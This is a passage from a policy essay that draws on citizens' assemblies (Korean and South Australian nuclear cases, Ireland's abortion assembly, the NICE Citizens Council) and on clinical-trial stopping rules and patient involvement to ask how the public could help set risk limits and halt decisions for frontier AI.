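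Among people with an opinion, support for the reactors hardly changed, going from 57% in the first survey to 59% in the other two. The process mainly helped undecided people make up their minds, and they divided in much the same way as everyone else. But some people may have switched in opposite directions, which these totals would not show. The committee's chairman, Kim Ji-hyung, told reporters that many participants in their 20s and 30s had changed their views (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*).

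World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reported that Moon accepted the result within days and asked people who had supported his pledge to do the same. In the last survey, 53.2% of participants wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, 35.5% wanted the same amount and only 9.7% wanted more, according to Power Magazine. Moon ruled out new reactors, but a new government can reverse a policy much more easily than it can undo a completed reactor, and Yoon Suk-yeol, who became president in 2022, reversed the phase-out.

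The people who lived beside the reactors had no special say, and The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) listed the neglect of their views among the exercise's limits. Participants did care about local people and businesses, which were the third most common topic in their written answers to the final survey. In *Compensation to Local Residents*, Kim and Yim (2018) attributed this to recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one heard last. Opponents of the reactors had given a speech shortly before that survey, and the earlier materials had hardly mentioned moving or compensating residents. This explanation is plausible, but Kim and Yim had no comparison group that missed the speech. The opponents also lost the vote, so the speech may have changed what participants asked for without changing the outcome.

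Three years later, officials consulted local people about expanding nuclear waste storage at another plant. The panel's 145 members came from the city of Gyeongju, including three towns near the plant, and 81.4% approved the expansion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*. People who live near a hazard are therefore not always more cautious than the rest of the country. But somebody had to decide who counted as local, and the panel excluded people just outside the city.

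### Nuclear waste in South Australia

In May 2016, a royal commission, a type of public inquiry, recommended that South Australia make money by storing and disposing of other countries' nuclear waste. The state's premier, Jay Weatherill, wanted the public to help decide. A jury of 52 randomly chosen citizens first picked issues from the commission's report for everyone to discuss. The government then held more than 200 public sessions, and a second jury of 328 met for six days over three weekends. The government asked this jury under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the plan.

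Two-thirds of the jurors opposed South Australia's proposed nuclear waste site under any circumstances, and a third would have supported it on certain conditions. The jury had heard from about 100 witnesses. In its report, the jury complained of too little information, doubted the economic case and objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. Jurors also did not trust the government to build, run and regulate the site properly, as SBS's *Jury knocks back SA nuclear dump proposal* reported. Such distrust is a sensible reason to reject a hazard even if its estimated risk is low, because the estimate assumes competent management. Jurors considering an AI model would also have to judge whether they trusted its developer to manage it properly.

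The jury's organisers and critics disagreed about whether it was fair. *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (Carson, 2017) reviewed the process for the newDemocracy Foundation, which had overseen it. Carson criticised the government agency for distributing one-sided material during the public sessions, which led jurors to suspect that officials had already decided. On the first day, speakers explained how the royal commission had worked instead of what the state would build, so jurors began questioning witnesses with less information than planned. Carson would have preferred several smaller juries, partly because each could have heard different experts.

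She was also unhappy with some of the jurors. Opponents of the plan began wearing red dots on their name tags to signal "no", and the foundation recorded about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* suggested that the selection favoured people who had chosen to take part. Carson found little sign of this, and estimated that about 5% of the jurors held strong views, much like the wider public. If all of these roughly 16 people voted no, so did about 65% of the remaining jurors, so activists' votes alone cannot explain the result, though activists could have influenced other jurors.

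Anti-nuclear campaigners made the opposite complaint. In Green's *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*, the editor of the newsletter *Nuclear Monitor* called the jury part of the government's attempt to manufacture support. The jury nevertheless rejected the waste dump plan.

Weatherill still proposed a referendum, with a veto for the Aboriginal community at any chosen site, but the main opposition party had turned against the plan and he dropped it in 2017. The jury's decision has held, though the loss of cross-party support may have done just as much to end the plan.

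### Time limits for abortion in Ireland

The Irish case is closer to setting a threshold, because citizens had to choose a number. In 2016, Ireland's constitution gave a foetus a right to life equal to the pregnant woman's, and abortion was legal only if her life was at risk. The Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, asked a Citizens' Assembly to consider changing this. Its chair was a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy, and its other 99 members were chosen at random. The assembly heard from campaigners and from medical, legal and ethical experts over five weekends, then voted in April 2017.

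The organisers' draft ballot listed eight possible grounds for a legal abortion. Members got the list extended to 13, with socio-economic reasons among the additions, according to newDemocracy Foundation's *Citizens Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared* (2017). For each ground, members could vote for "never", a limit of 12 weeks, a limit of 22 weeks or no time limit.

The votes on abortion without restriction as to reasons, which Her.ie reported, show how a group can arrive at a limit even when its members don't agree on one.

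| Latest point at which a member would allow it | Votes | Members who would still allow it at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 29 | – |
| 12 weeks | 25 | 52 of 81 (64%) |
| 22 weeks | 23 | 27 of 81 (33%) |
| No limit | 4 | 4 of 81 (5%) |

Fewer than a third of the voters picked 12 weeks, but it was the latest limit that a majority could accept. A citizens' assembly on AI could apply the same majority rule to a risk limit, as in the earlier example with five affected people.

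Wording also affected support. Support for abortion because of a "serious" risk to the woman's health was 87%, but 74% without the word "serious". Limits for AI often contain words like this, and the 13-percentage-point difference suggests that citizens notice them.

The assembly's recommendations went to a parliamentary committee, which rejected two, according to University Observer's *Eighth Amendment committee vote in favour of repeal*. One would have allowed abortion for socio-economic reasons up to 22 weeks, which the committee considered "unnecessary", The University Times reported. The government based its bill largely on the committee's version of the recommendations, according to *Health (Regulation of Termination of Pregnancy) Bill 2018* by parliamentary researchers Reddy and Nolan (2018).

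| Ground | Assembly | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Any reason | Up to 12 weeks | Up to 12 weeks, after a three-day wait |
| Socio-economic reasons | Up to 22 weeks | Not a separate ground |
| Risk to the woman's health | Legal even if the risk is not serious | Serious harm only, and before the foetus could survive outside the womb, except in an emergency |
| Foetal abnormality likely to cause death before or soon after birth | No time limit | No time limit |
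| Other significant foetal abnormality | Legal | Not a separate ground |

The law kept the assembly's main limit but was stricter after 12 weeks. The assembly proposed the limits, elected politicians changed some of them, and the electorate voted on the constitution. The government published an outline of the bill two months before the referendum, so people could see what was likely to follow. Voters approved the constitutional change by 66.4% to 33.6%. According to a 2026 guide from Ireland's Health Service Executive, the 2018 act is still the law.

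Ireland's Citizens' Assembly voted on whether to replace or delete the constitutional ban on abortion before it voted on when abortion should be legal. Members chose to replace the ban, which some people took as a sign of caution until the later votes showed how much change members wanted. I-CONnect's *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly* attributes the confusion partly to the order of the ballots. An assembly on AI could mislead people in the same way if it voted on who should order halts before it voted on the limit.

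### Exceptions to a price limit in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service on which treatments to fund. It compares treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), the equivalent of one year of life in full health. From 2004, treatments normally had to cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 for each QALY gained. The money for a more expensive treatment has to come from other patients' care, so setting this limit means weighing one group's health against another's.

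NICE's experts could calculate costs, but NICE accepted that it had no special right to decide the public's values. In 2002 it therefore set up a Citizens Council, whose members broadly represented the population. In November 2008, it asked 29 of them when it should recommend a treatment that costs more than the limit. Two members thought it never should. The other 27 voted on 15 possible reasons for doing so. The Council's *Departing from the threshold* (2008) lists all of them, and the table shows a selection.

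| Reason to exceed the limit | Votes out of 27 |
|---|---|
| The treatment saves lives | 24 |
| The patients are children | 22 |
| The illness is rare | 20 |
| The patients are socially disadvantaged | 13 |
| The treatment extends life | 10 |
| The stakeholders are highly persuasive | 0 |

The council described its conclusions as support for NICE's existing practice of considering more than cost. Its earlier work had more influence. *NICE and Fair?* (Charlton, 2019) found from policy documents and interviews that this work helped NICE develop ethical principles that NICE's committees used from 2005.

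In 2009, NICE gave special priority to treatments that extend the lives of terminally ill people, which in practice raised the limit for those treatments to £50,000 per QALY. For example, a cancer drug that costs an extra £30,000 and adds 0.75 QALYs costs £40,000 per QALY, so it would fail the normal test but could pass this one. Months earlier, giving priority to extending life had received only 10 of the council's 27 votes. NICE adopted the rule after a public and political outcry over its rejection of several cancer drugs, so persuasive stakeholders seem to have influenced the decision.

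The council met for the last time in 2015. In April 2026, the normal limit was due to rise to between £25,000 and £35,000, its first increase in 20 years according to OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*. NICE's board slides, *Changes to cost effectiveness threshold*, linked the change to a trade deal with the United States and to support for the life sciences industry. The health department also planned to give its minister the power to tell NICE what limit to use. A higher limit may be justified, but trade negotiators have no better claim than the Citizens Council to decide how to share care between patients.

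### Citizens' panels on AI

Several companies and governments have asked the public about AI. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model to follow the resulting rules. The same year, Meta and a Stanford University laboratory held a deliberative poll of more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about how chatbots should behave. In 2024, Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen people to spend three weekends discussing AI's role in Europe. These exercises produced principles and rules of behaviour, but none of the organisers asked what chance of catastrophe would be acceptable or when a developer should stop.

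The European Union held a larger panel in 2026. Around 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met in three sessions and made 23 recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. Their task was to strengthen democratic life, not to set a limit on risk, and AI was one of many topics, alongside social media, inequality and crisis preparedness. But the EU has shown that it can bring together a sample of its whole population within three months, so it could ask a similar panel how much risk from frontier models is too much.

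Taiwan's assemblies on AI risks have gone further by setting conditions that systems must meet to enter the country. But these conditions are meant to prevent fraud, and setting them does not require anyone to name an acceptable probability of mass death.

Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make public deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. It calls for both local community assemblies and global citizen deliberation. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, is its interim secretariat. The campaign published a white paper in July 2026, held events in Geneva and made recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit that any community could use to run an assembly.

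This plan is more gradual than Landemore's proposal for a global assembly that would set the pace of frontier AI. Its main advantage is that communities would not have to wait for a company or government to invite them. However, a hundred assemblies that each discuss AI in their own way will not produce a common limit. They would need to answer at least one identical question, with the same measure of harm and the same choice of probabilities, before anyone could combine their answers.

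### Who controls an assembly

Critics of assemblies suspect that the body that sets one up controls the result by writing the question, choosing the witnesses and deciding what to do with the answer. The two nuclear cases count against a strong version of this charge. Moon had promised to stop the reactors, and some Korean commentators had complained that suspending construction beforehand would push participants towards stopping for good, but his panel voted to finish the reactors. South Australia's jury rejected the waste plan that the state's government had promoted.

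The method also does not always favour one side of the nuclear debate. Matsui (2020) compared the Korean exercise with a deliberative poll that Japan held in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident. Support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly in Japan, while in Korea support grew both for finishing the reactors and for phasing out nuclear power in the long run.

But we can't infer how often conveners get the result they want from two cases in which they didn't. An assembly that surprises the government attracts reporters and researchers, while one that approves the government's plan may attract neither. Counting the outcomes also wouldn't show whether conveners manipulate assemblies, because good arguments can lead to approval as easily as manipulation can.

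#### The question

The convener's influence is easiest to see in the choice of question. NICE asked citizens when it should exceed its limit of £20,000 to £30,000, but not whether that limit was right. An AI company could likewise ask citizens which safeguards would justify releasing a model above its risk threshold, without asking what the threshold should be. The citizens could answer freely and still have no influence over the threshold, which is the most important number.

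Letting citizens change the question helps. Members of Ireland's assembly added grounds for abortion that the organisers had left out, and a majority then supported allowing it for socio-economic reasons. This is good evidence that being able to add options made a difference, although parliament rejected that particular recommendation. Members still had to choose between 12 weeks, 22 weeks and no limit, so nobody could vote for 16 weeks. South Australia's first jury also helped set its agenda, and Carson reported that both its members and the government were very satisfied with it. Members of an assembly setting a risk limit should at least be able to add stricter and looser numbers to the list.

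#### The evidence

Korea had the most thorough protections against biased evidence. Both sides wrote their own chapters, the committee varied their order, and an institute at Seoul National University oversaw the process. Officials published minutes of the committee's meetings, and national television broadcast debates between academics so that the public could hear the same arguments. There is little sign that the materials favoured either side, since the balance of opinion among people who had made up their minds barely changed. But the materials may have been biased in a way that cancelled out some other influence, such as the news. In *Why deliberative polling?*, James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, recommended a control group for the Korean exercise because it would help researchers separate these effects.

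*Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed 6,232 statements from an event in which 617 people talked in 116 groups. Opinion in a group tended to move towards the positions that members had spoken up for. The link was stronger when they gave good reasons, but novel arguments did not strengthen it. This is somewhat reassuring, because if good reasons persuade people, a convener cannot sway an assembly just by repeating a slogan. But a convener could still give one side better-prepared witnesses, so that participants heard more good reasons from that side.

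This is a particular danger for AI, because developers hold much of the evidence about their own models. Letting critics write half of a briefing does little good if they cannot test the model. They would need the same access as the company's witnesses and enough time to use it before the assembly meets.

#### The follow-up

Conveners have the most power after the vote. Moon could have ignored his panel, Ireland's parliament dropped two recommendations, and NICE adopted a priority that its council had not supported and later stopped calling meetings. No safeguard within the assembly's own procedures could have prevented any of this. The risk of political damage offers some protection. Moon had publicly committed himself to the result, and the Belgian experiment described earlier suggests that ignoring citizens can look worse than never asking them. But the damage depends on people noticing,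 and few did when NICE's council stopped meeting.

Most evidence on the safeguards comes from single cases that used several together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Researchers could test the convener's influence by drawing two assemblies at random from the same population and giving them the same question about an AI risk limit. A developer would choose the witnesses and write the briefing for one, and an independent body would do so for the other. If the two groups chose very different limits, developers should not run such assemblies. Ensuring follow-up on an assembly's recommendations requires a legal remedy, such as a statute that fixes when the assembly meets, guarantees its budget and requires a public reply to each recommendation, so that a regulator or company could not quietly let the follow-up lapse.

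## Patients in trial design and in decisions to stop

Researchers sometimes end a clinical trial early because the treatment is killing people, or because it works so well that it would be wrong to keep withholding it from the control group. Unlike the organisers of most citizens' assemblies, they write down beforehand what result would justify stopping, and an independent committee compares the data, including deaths, with that limit during the trial. Patients now help plan many trials but seldom sit on these committees.

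### How a trial stops early

In a typical drug trial, a computer randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or a comparison such as a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. This keeps hopes and fears from influencing the results. It also prevents the people running the trial from seeing whether one group is doing worse, so someone else has to check.

An independent data monitoring committee reviews a trial's results while the trial is running and can recommend that it continue, change or stop. Allaway, Soulsby and colleagues (2026) explain in *Including patient and public contributors on clinical trial Independent Data Monitoring Committees* that the committee's independent members are generally two clinicians and a statistician, and that they are often the only people who see the results before the trial ends. Their recommendation goes to a steering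 committee, which oversees the trial for its sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it.

Looking at a trial's data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Researchers usually judge a difference between groups by its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatment had no effect. They call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. If they looked four times and stopped as soon as it fell below 0.05, a treatment with no effect would have about a 13% chance of appearing to help or harm, instead of the 5% chance with a single look.

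The Haybittle–Peto rule, which John Haybittle and Richard Peto proposed in the 1970s, limits false alarms from repeated looks at the data by requiring a p-value below 0.001 to stop a trial at any interim look. Three such looks add at most 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a false alarm, so the final test needs almost no adjustment. The planners of *CONFIRM*, a trial of the drug nivolumab in people with the cancer mesothelioma, gave another reason for the rule. They wanted "proof beyond reasonable doubt" of either benefit or harm, because the result would have to convince other doctors to change their practice.

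*The World Health Organization ACTION-I*, the protocol for a trial of steroids for women at risk of giving birth early, provides realistic numbers for an example. The researchers planned to examine the data after about 800, 1,500 and 3,500 participants, and assumed that 25% of babies would die without the treatment. Suppose that at the first of these analyses each group has 400 babies, and that 100 have died in the placebo group and 60 in the steroid group.

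1. The death rates are 25% and 15%, a difference of 0.10.
2. If the steroid had no effect, the best estimate of the death rate in both groups would be 160 ÷ 800, or 20%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is √(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/400 + 1/400)), or about 0.028.
3. The difference is therefore about 3.5 standard errors. A p-value of 0.001 corresponds to 3.29, so the result crosses the boundary.

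The next table keeps the 100 placebo deaths and varies the number in the steroid group.

| Deaths among 400 babies in the steroid group | p-value | Crosses the boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.0004 | Yes, for benefit |
| 63 | 0.0012 | No |
| 70 | 0.01 | No |
| 142 | 0.0012 | No |
| 143 | 0.0009 | Yes, for harm |

A committee that followed the rule mechanically would continue the trial after 42 additional deaths in the steroid group, which places a very heavy burden of proof on anyone who suspects harm. But the rule only guides the committee, which can recommend stopping sooner. The actual trial stopped early, at its second interim look, because the steroid was helping. In the final results, published in 2020, 19.6% of newborns in the steroid group died, compared with 23.5% in the placebo group.

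Other trials use the same rule differently. The *Statistical analysis plan for the stepped wedge clinical trial Healing Right Way* allowed the committee overseeing a trial of rehabilitation services for Aboriginal Australians with brain injuries to recommend stopping if serious adverse events exceeded those in the control condition by three standard errors. It set no matching rule for benefit. Under the *Transfusion requirements in septic shock (TRISS) trial* protocol, if the first 500 patients' results crossed the 0.001 boundary, the trial would stop enrolling people while statisticians repeated the analysis with everyone who had joined in the meantime. The committee would recommend ending the trial if the second analysis confirmed the first. An AI company could respond to a dangerous test result in the same way, by pausing training at once and repeating the test before deciding what to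 do.

### Who holds each part of the decision

The five parts of a threshold decision belong to different bodies in a trial.

| Part | Who usually holds it | Patients' usual part in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of harm | The researchers who write the protocol | Often consulted |
| Limit | The same researchers, sometimes with the monitoring committee | May comment on the protocol |
| Risk estimate | The monitoring committee and its statistician | Rarely members |
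| Burden of proof | The protocol's authors, then the committee when it uses its judgement | Rarely members |
| Order to halt | The sponsor, usually through the steering committee | Increasingly members of the steering committee |

Regulators and ethics committees can also stop a trial. The sponsor normally appoints the monitoring committee, so the committee is not fully independent, but the sponsor cannot change the limit after seeing the results without being noticed. The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that researchers publish their stopping rules and any interim analyses, so readers can check whether the researchers followed the rules. In the AI halts of 2026, by contrast, the company controlled every part of the decision.

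Patients on a steering committee can help decide whether to end a trial, but they have to rely on the advice of a monitoring committee whose figures they have not seen. Members of a citizens' assembly would be in the same position if officials gave them an edited account of a secret AI incident.

### What patient involvement changes

Official rules increasingly expect patients to help design trials. *Seek and Ye Shall Not Find (Yet)* (Woolley, Woolley and Woolley, 2025) reports that the Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of research ethics, now calls for this, as does the guideline on good practice that drug regulators issue jointly. The Woolleys belong to a family that was facing another cancer diagnosis and wanted to find trials designed with patients. None of the public or company registries they could open let them search for such trials.

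Medical journals of the BMJ group require researchers to state whether they involved patients or the public. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reports that about 40% of these statements say they did. In *Patient and Public Involvement in Paediatric Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trials*, a survey of researchers who had run trials with children, just over half said they had involved patients or the public.

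The best evidence on the effects of patient involvement is about recruitment. Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention*, combined studies that compared recruitment with and without the help of patients or other laypeople. An odds ratio above 1 means that people were more likely to join a trial, or stay in it, when patients or laypeople had helped.

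| Outcome and studies | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment, 7 randomised studies | 1.16 | 1.01 to 1.34 |
| Enrolment, all 19 studies | 1.87 | 1.25 to 2.80 |
| Enrolment, helpers with lived experience of the condition | 3.14 | 1.89 to 5.22 |
| Enrolment, helpers without it | 1.07 | 0.74 to 1.53 |
| Retention, 3 randomised studies | 1.16 | 0.33 to 4.14 |
| Retention, all 5 studies | 1.20 | 0.52 to 2.77 |

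The first row is the most reliable, and the effect is small. If researchers approach 1,000 patients and 100 would normally enrol, involvement adds about 14, with a plausible range of 1 to 30. Almost all of these randomised studies tested involvement in preparing patient information, such as leaflets and videos.

The larger average in the second row comes from adding 12 studies that did not assign people at random, and whose results varied enormously. In one, fewer African Americans with diabetes joined when churches in Michigan tried to recruit them than when the health system did (odds ratio 0.41). The researchers suggested that people might not want their congregation to know about their illness. In another, Catholic church partners in Arizona, some of them at high risk of diabetes themselves, designed their own recruitment of Mexican Americans at risk of the disease, and the odds of joining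 were 13 times as high as with other methods. The two studies are too weak to prove much, but they give reason not to assume that any local organisation can speak for a community on any subject.

Lived experience may matter a great deal, and the comparison between the third and fourth rows supports inviting people with the condition, but not the claim that their presence triples enrolment. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.02), but Crocker and colleagues also examined about ten other characteristics. If none of ten unrelated characteristics mattered, there would still be an 18% chance that at least one would reach P = 0.02 by luck (1 − 0.98^10). The comparison also included the weaker studies.

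The retention results are compatible with a large improvement or a large deterioration. Only one programme aimed to keep people in a trial. It gave participants support from trained members of their own community and improved retention, with an odds ratio of 2.52.

A newer randomised test found no clear effect. In *Can a Public and Patient Involvement (PPI) Informed Participant Information Leaflet*, O'Neill, Knapp and colleagues (2025) had 16 cancer survivors improve the leaflet for a trial of exercise and diet advice after cancer treatment. Of the people who received the new leaflet, 30.7% joined, compared with 26.6% of those who received the standard one (odds ratio 1.22, interval 0.74 to 2.01). Retention was slightly lower with the new leaflet, and people gave the two leaflets almost the same rating for help in deciding. With only 307 people, the study was too small for its enrolment result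 to contradict the earlier average of 1.16. It would have needed about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

The survivors also asked for the leaflet to put more emphasis on the possible benefits of taking part. Twelve of the 16 had completed an earlier version of the same programme, so they probably thought well of it. Past participants can make a trial more attractive without making anyone more careful about its risks. Similarly, an AI company that recruits its public advisers from keen users of its models is likely to get advice on how to explain a release more often than advice to delay one.

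### Changing the measure of harm

Patients influence a halt more directly if they change what researchers count as harm. In *Beyond Participation*, Farah, Kenney and colleagues (2023) searched 2,768 records for studies of patients helping to design cancer trials and found seven that qualified. In a British breast cancer study, patients drew attention to quality of life as an outcome. In a study of oesophageal cancer, they steered the researchers towards reducing toxic side effects. Researchers in an American project revised their main outcomes after consulting patients.

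These changes matter because a monitoring committee can act only on what the trial records. If researchers count deaths but not exhaustion or nerve damage, the committee could let a treatment continue that most patients would have stopped taking. America's nuclear safety goals have the same fault, since they cover deaths but not the loss of a home.

However, the evidence for these benefits is mostly researchers' own accounts. *Evaluating the “return on patient engagement initiatives” in medicines research and development* (Vat, Finlay and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 91 publications and listed 18 benefits and 5 costs. It described the existing assessments as weak and often anecdotal, partly because researchers rarely run the same trial without patient involvement for comparison. Several of the review's authors worked for drug companies, which have an interest in showing that involvement is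 worthwhile.

### Whether safety decisions improve

Nobody has shown that patient involvement improves decisions to stop a trial. Crocker and colleagues found no study of how enrolment or retention changed when patients helped to choose the research question or design the trial. Enrolment is also a poor measure of safety, because a persuasive leaflet would raise it whether or not the trial was safe.

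Allaway and colleagues came closest to the question by placing one patient or public member on the monitoring committee of each of four cancer trials run from Southampton. The new members had introductory meetings about the trial, the committee's work and the statistics, then went through the data report with a statistician. One asked questions that led staff to discover incorrect data. Another noticed that the ethnicity of five patients was missing, and staff asked the hospitals for it. The committees' chairs mostly welcomed the new members, but there was no evidence that having them there changed any committee's decision.

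That is not surprising, because the evaluation covered only first meetings and relied on questionnaires sent to those involved. The lead researcher of another trial refused to take part, fearing that a layperson could not follow the clinical discussion, so the teams running the four trials may have been unusually welcoming to lay members. Still, the pilot is evidence against that fear. It also suggests that a lay member can help with the risk estimate, since a committee working from wrong data may miss a real danger.

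A better test would give a dozen committees, half of them with patient members, the interim data from old trials whose outcomes are known, and compare when each committee would have stopped each trial. Until someone does this, the argument for including patients in safety decisions depends on their right to a say and their knowledge of living with the disease.

Patients and researchers differ slightly on what public members are for. *Understanding and optimising patient and public involvement in trial oversight*, an observational study of eight trials, found that researchers valued public members for their perspective and for practical help such as commenting on documents. The public members largely agreed, but also saw their role as "quality control" and making sure the trial did no harm. To guard against harm, they would need to see data on it, which a steering committee does not normally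 provide.

### A limit checked against patients' preferences

The TARGIT-A trial brought patients closer to setting the limit. It compared two ways of giving radiotherapy to 2,298 women with early breast cancer (Vaidya, Bulsara et al., 2020, *Long term survival and local control outcomes*). The standard method was daily sessions for three to six weeks after surgery. The new one was a single dose during the operation, which was enough for about 80% of the women assigned to it.

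The new method was much more convenient, but cancer might return in the breast more often. The researchers therefore set a non-inferiority margin, the maximum increase in risk that they would accept in exchange for the convenience. The margin was 2.5 percentage points over five years, or 25 additional recurrences per 1,000 women.

Cancer returned in 2.11% of women who had the new method and 0.95% of those who had the standard one. The difference was 1.16 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.32 to 1.99. The top of the interval was below 2.5, so the new method passed. Women who had the new method had 13 more recurrences but 14 fewer deaths, although the difference in overall survival could be due to chance.

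Requiring the whole interval to be below the margin puts the burden of proof on the new treatment. With a quarter as many women, the interval would have been about twice as wide, from roughly −0.5 to 2.8, and the new treatment would have failed the test with the same difference of 1.16 points. In a parallel study, 1,153 women had either the standard treatment or the single dose in a second operation, weeks after the first. By 2013 the results for giving the dose in a second operation had crossed the margin, and doctors stopped giving it that way.

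Patients joined the steering committee when the trial began, and the steering and monitoring committees each had a patient advocate. But no patients took part in the original design in 1999 and 2000, when the researchers chose the margin of 2.5 points. Vaidya and colleagues defended this margin partly with studies from the United States, Australia and Europe, which suggested that patients found it acceptable. They also cited evidence that a difference below 10 points does not worsen survival, and noted that a similar trial had used a margin of 7.

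Checking a limit against patients' preferences gives them less power than letting them choose it. The check can show that most patients would reject a margin, but it cannot show that they would have chosen 2.5 over 1.5 or 4. None of the twelve AI companies' frameworks described even this much, though a company could do it without giving up control of the decision. The margin determined whether doctors could recommend the new method, but each woman could still ask for the standard one.

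### Patients who wanted a drug back

Patients had more influence over natalizumab, the multiple sclerosis drug whose users accepted more risk than neurologists did in the German surveys. Its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, stopped selling it in February 2005, three months after American regulators approved it, because two people in a trial had developed the brain infection PML. A search of trial records found a third case, making three among about 3,100 patients. Yousry and colleagues reported in 2006 that the risk was about 1 in 1,000, but with so few cases it could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 350.

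At a public FDA hearing in March 2006, patients testified that they understood the danger and would rather accept it than go on losing the ability to walk or see. The FDA's expert advisers voted unanimously to bring the drug back, and it returned in June. The agency attached conditions, including a programme that registered every American patient and required regular checks for signs of infection.

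The risk turned out to be about twice the original estimate. Bloomgren and colleagues reported in 2012 that doctors had confirmed 212 cases of PML among 99,571 treated patients by the end of February that year, or 2.1 per 1,000. They found a risk of at most about 0.09 per 1,000 for patients with no antibodies to the virus that causes PML, and about 11 per 1,000 for those who had the antibodies, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and had used natalizumab for more than two years. Doctors could then steer patients in the higher-risk group towards other treatments.

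The decision to bring the drug back still looks right. The main trial's results imply that the drug kept about 120 of every 1,000 patients from getting worse over two years, against about two cases of PML. The comparison is rough, because PML is often far worse than two years of decline and the risk grows with longer use. But the later PML figure was within the range experts already thought possible when the patients testified. With the registry, the FDA also did not have to rely on the first estimate for long.

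People who travel to a hearing to ask for a drug are not typical patients, and those who would refuse it have little reason to attend. The testimony was good evidence that some patients would accept the risk, and that was enough to make the drug available, as with the obesity implant.

### Communities that stopped a trial

At about the same time, protests ended two trials meant to test whether tenofovir, a drug doctors already used to treat HIV, could also prevent infection. In Cambodia, researchers planned to enrol 960 women, mostly sex workers. A sex workers' organisation objected that nobody had properly consulted the women, and it asked for long-term health insurance in case the drug harmed them. The prime minister, Hun Sen, stopped the trial in August 2004, before it had begun.

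In Cameroon, 400 women had joined a trial of pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV. Local activists and the Paris branch of the campaign group Act Up said the women received too little advice on avoiding HIV and had no guarantee of treatment if they became infected. The government suspended the trial in February 2005. *The Abandoned Trials of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV* (Singh and Mills, 2005) describes how researchers and activists disagreed about what the sponsors owed participants.

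No monitoring committee had found that tenofovir was harming anyone. In 2007, Peterson and colleagues published the available data, which covered 936 women in Cameroon, Ghana and Nigeria. The Nigerian site had also closed early, for unrelated reasons. Side effects were no more common with tenofovir than with a placebo. Only eight women had caught HIV, two on tenofovir and six on the placebo. If the drug had no effect, a split at least that favourable to it would still occur about 14% of the time, so the trial could not show whether it worked.

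An answer came several years later, in 2011, when researchers in Kenya and Uganda reported that tenofovir reduced infections by about two-thirds among people whose partners had HIV. Two later trials among African women found no protection, largely because few participants took the drugs regularly, so it is uncertain how much sooner the abandoned trials would have produced an answer. But halting them clearly lost knowledge, and women like those who had protested needed it most.

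The protesters had reasonable demands, but when the research ended, the Cambodian women got neither the insurance nor the drug. A protest can stop a trial but is a poor way to negotiate its terms, and the women had no seat on a body where they could have negotiated earlier. In 2007 the United Nations' AIDS programme and AVAC, an HIV prevention group, published guidelines advising researchers to involve communities from the planning stage. AI companies that exclude the public from their decisions could face similar opposition from people who want better safeguards but can only demand that everything stop.

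### Who pays the patient groups

Industry can capture patient organisations too, since many receive money from the companies whose products they discuss. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy et al., 2017) examined 104 of the largest such groups in the United States. At least 83% received money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39% had a current or former industry executive on their board.

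Smaller groups depend on industry less. Rose and colleagues (2017) surveyed a broader sample of American organisations in *Patient Advocacy Organizations, Industry Funding, and Conflicts of Interest*. About 67% of those that answered had received industry money in the past year, but only 12% got more than half their income from it. About 8% of leaders said they had felt pressure to adopt positions that suited corporate donors. The true figure may be higher, because leaders may not notice such pressure or may not want to admit it.

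*Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri et al., 2020) reviewed 26 studies from several countries. Between 20% and 83% of organisations had industry funding, depending on the study, and only 27% of the funded ones disclosed it on their websites. In the four studies that compared funding with groups' positions on controversial issues, funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests.

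As with the FDA's expert advisers, the companies may have chosen people who already agreed with them. Either way, the best-funded patient groups in the public debate tend to favour the sponsor. Requiring every group to disclose its funding would help listeners judge what they hear, but it would not fund groups that disagree with the sponsor.

### The eteplirsen dispute

The argument about patient influence became especially heated over eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. This inherited disease destroys the muscles, almost always in boys. Most can no longer walk by their early teens, and many die in their twenties or thirties. They lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and eteplirsen helps some of them make a shortened version of it.

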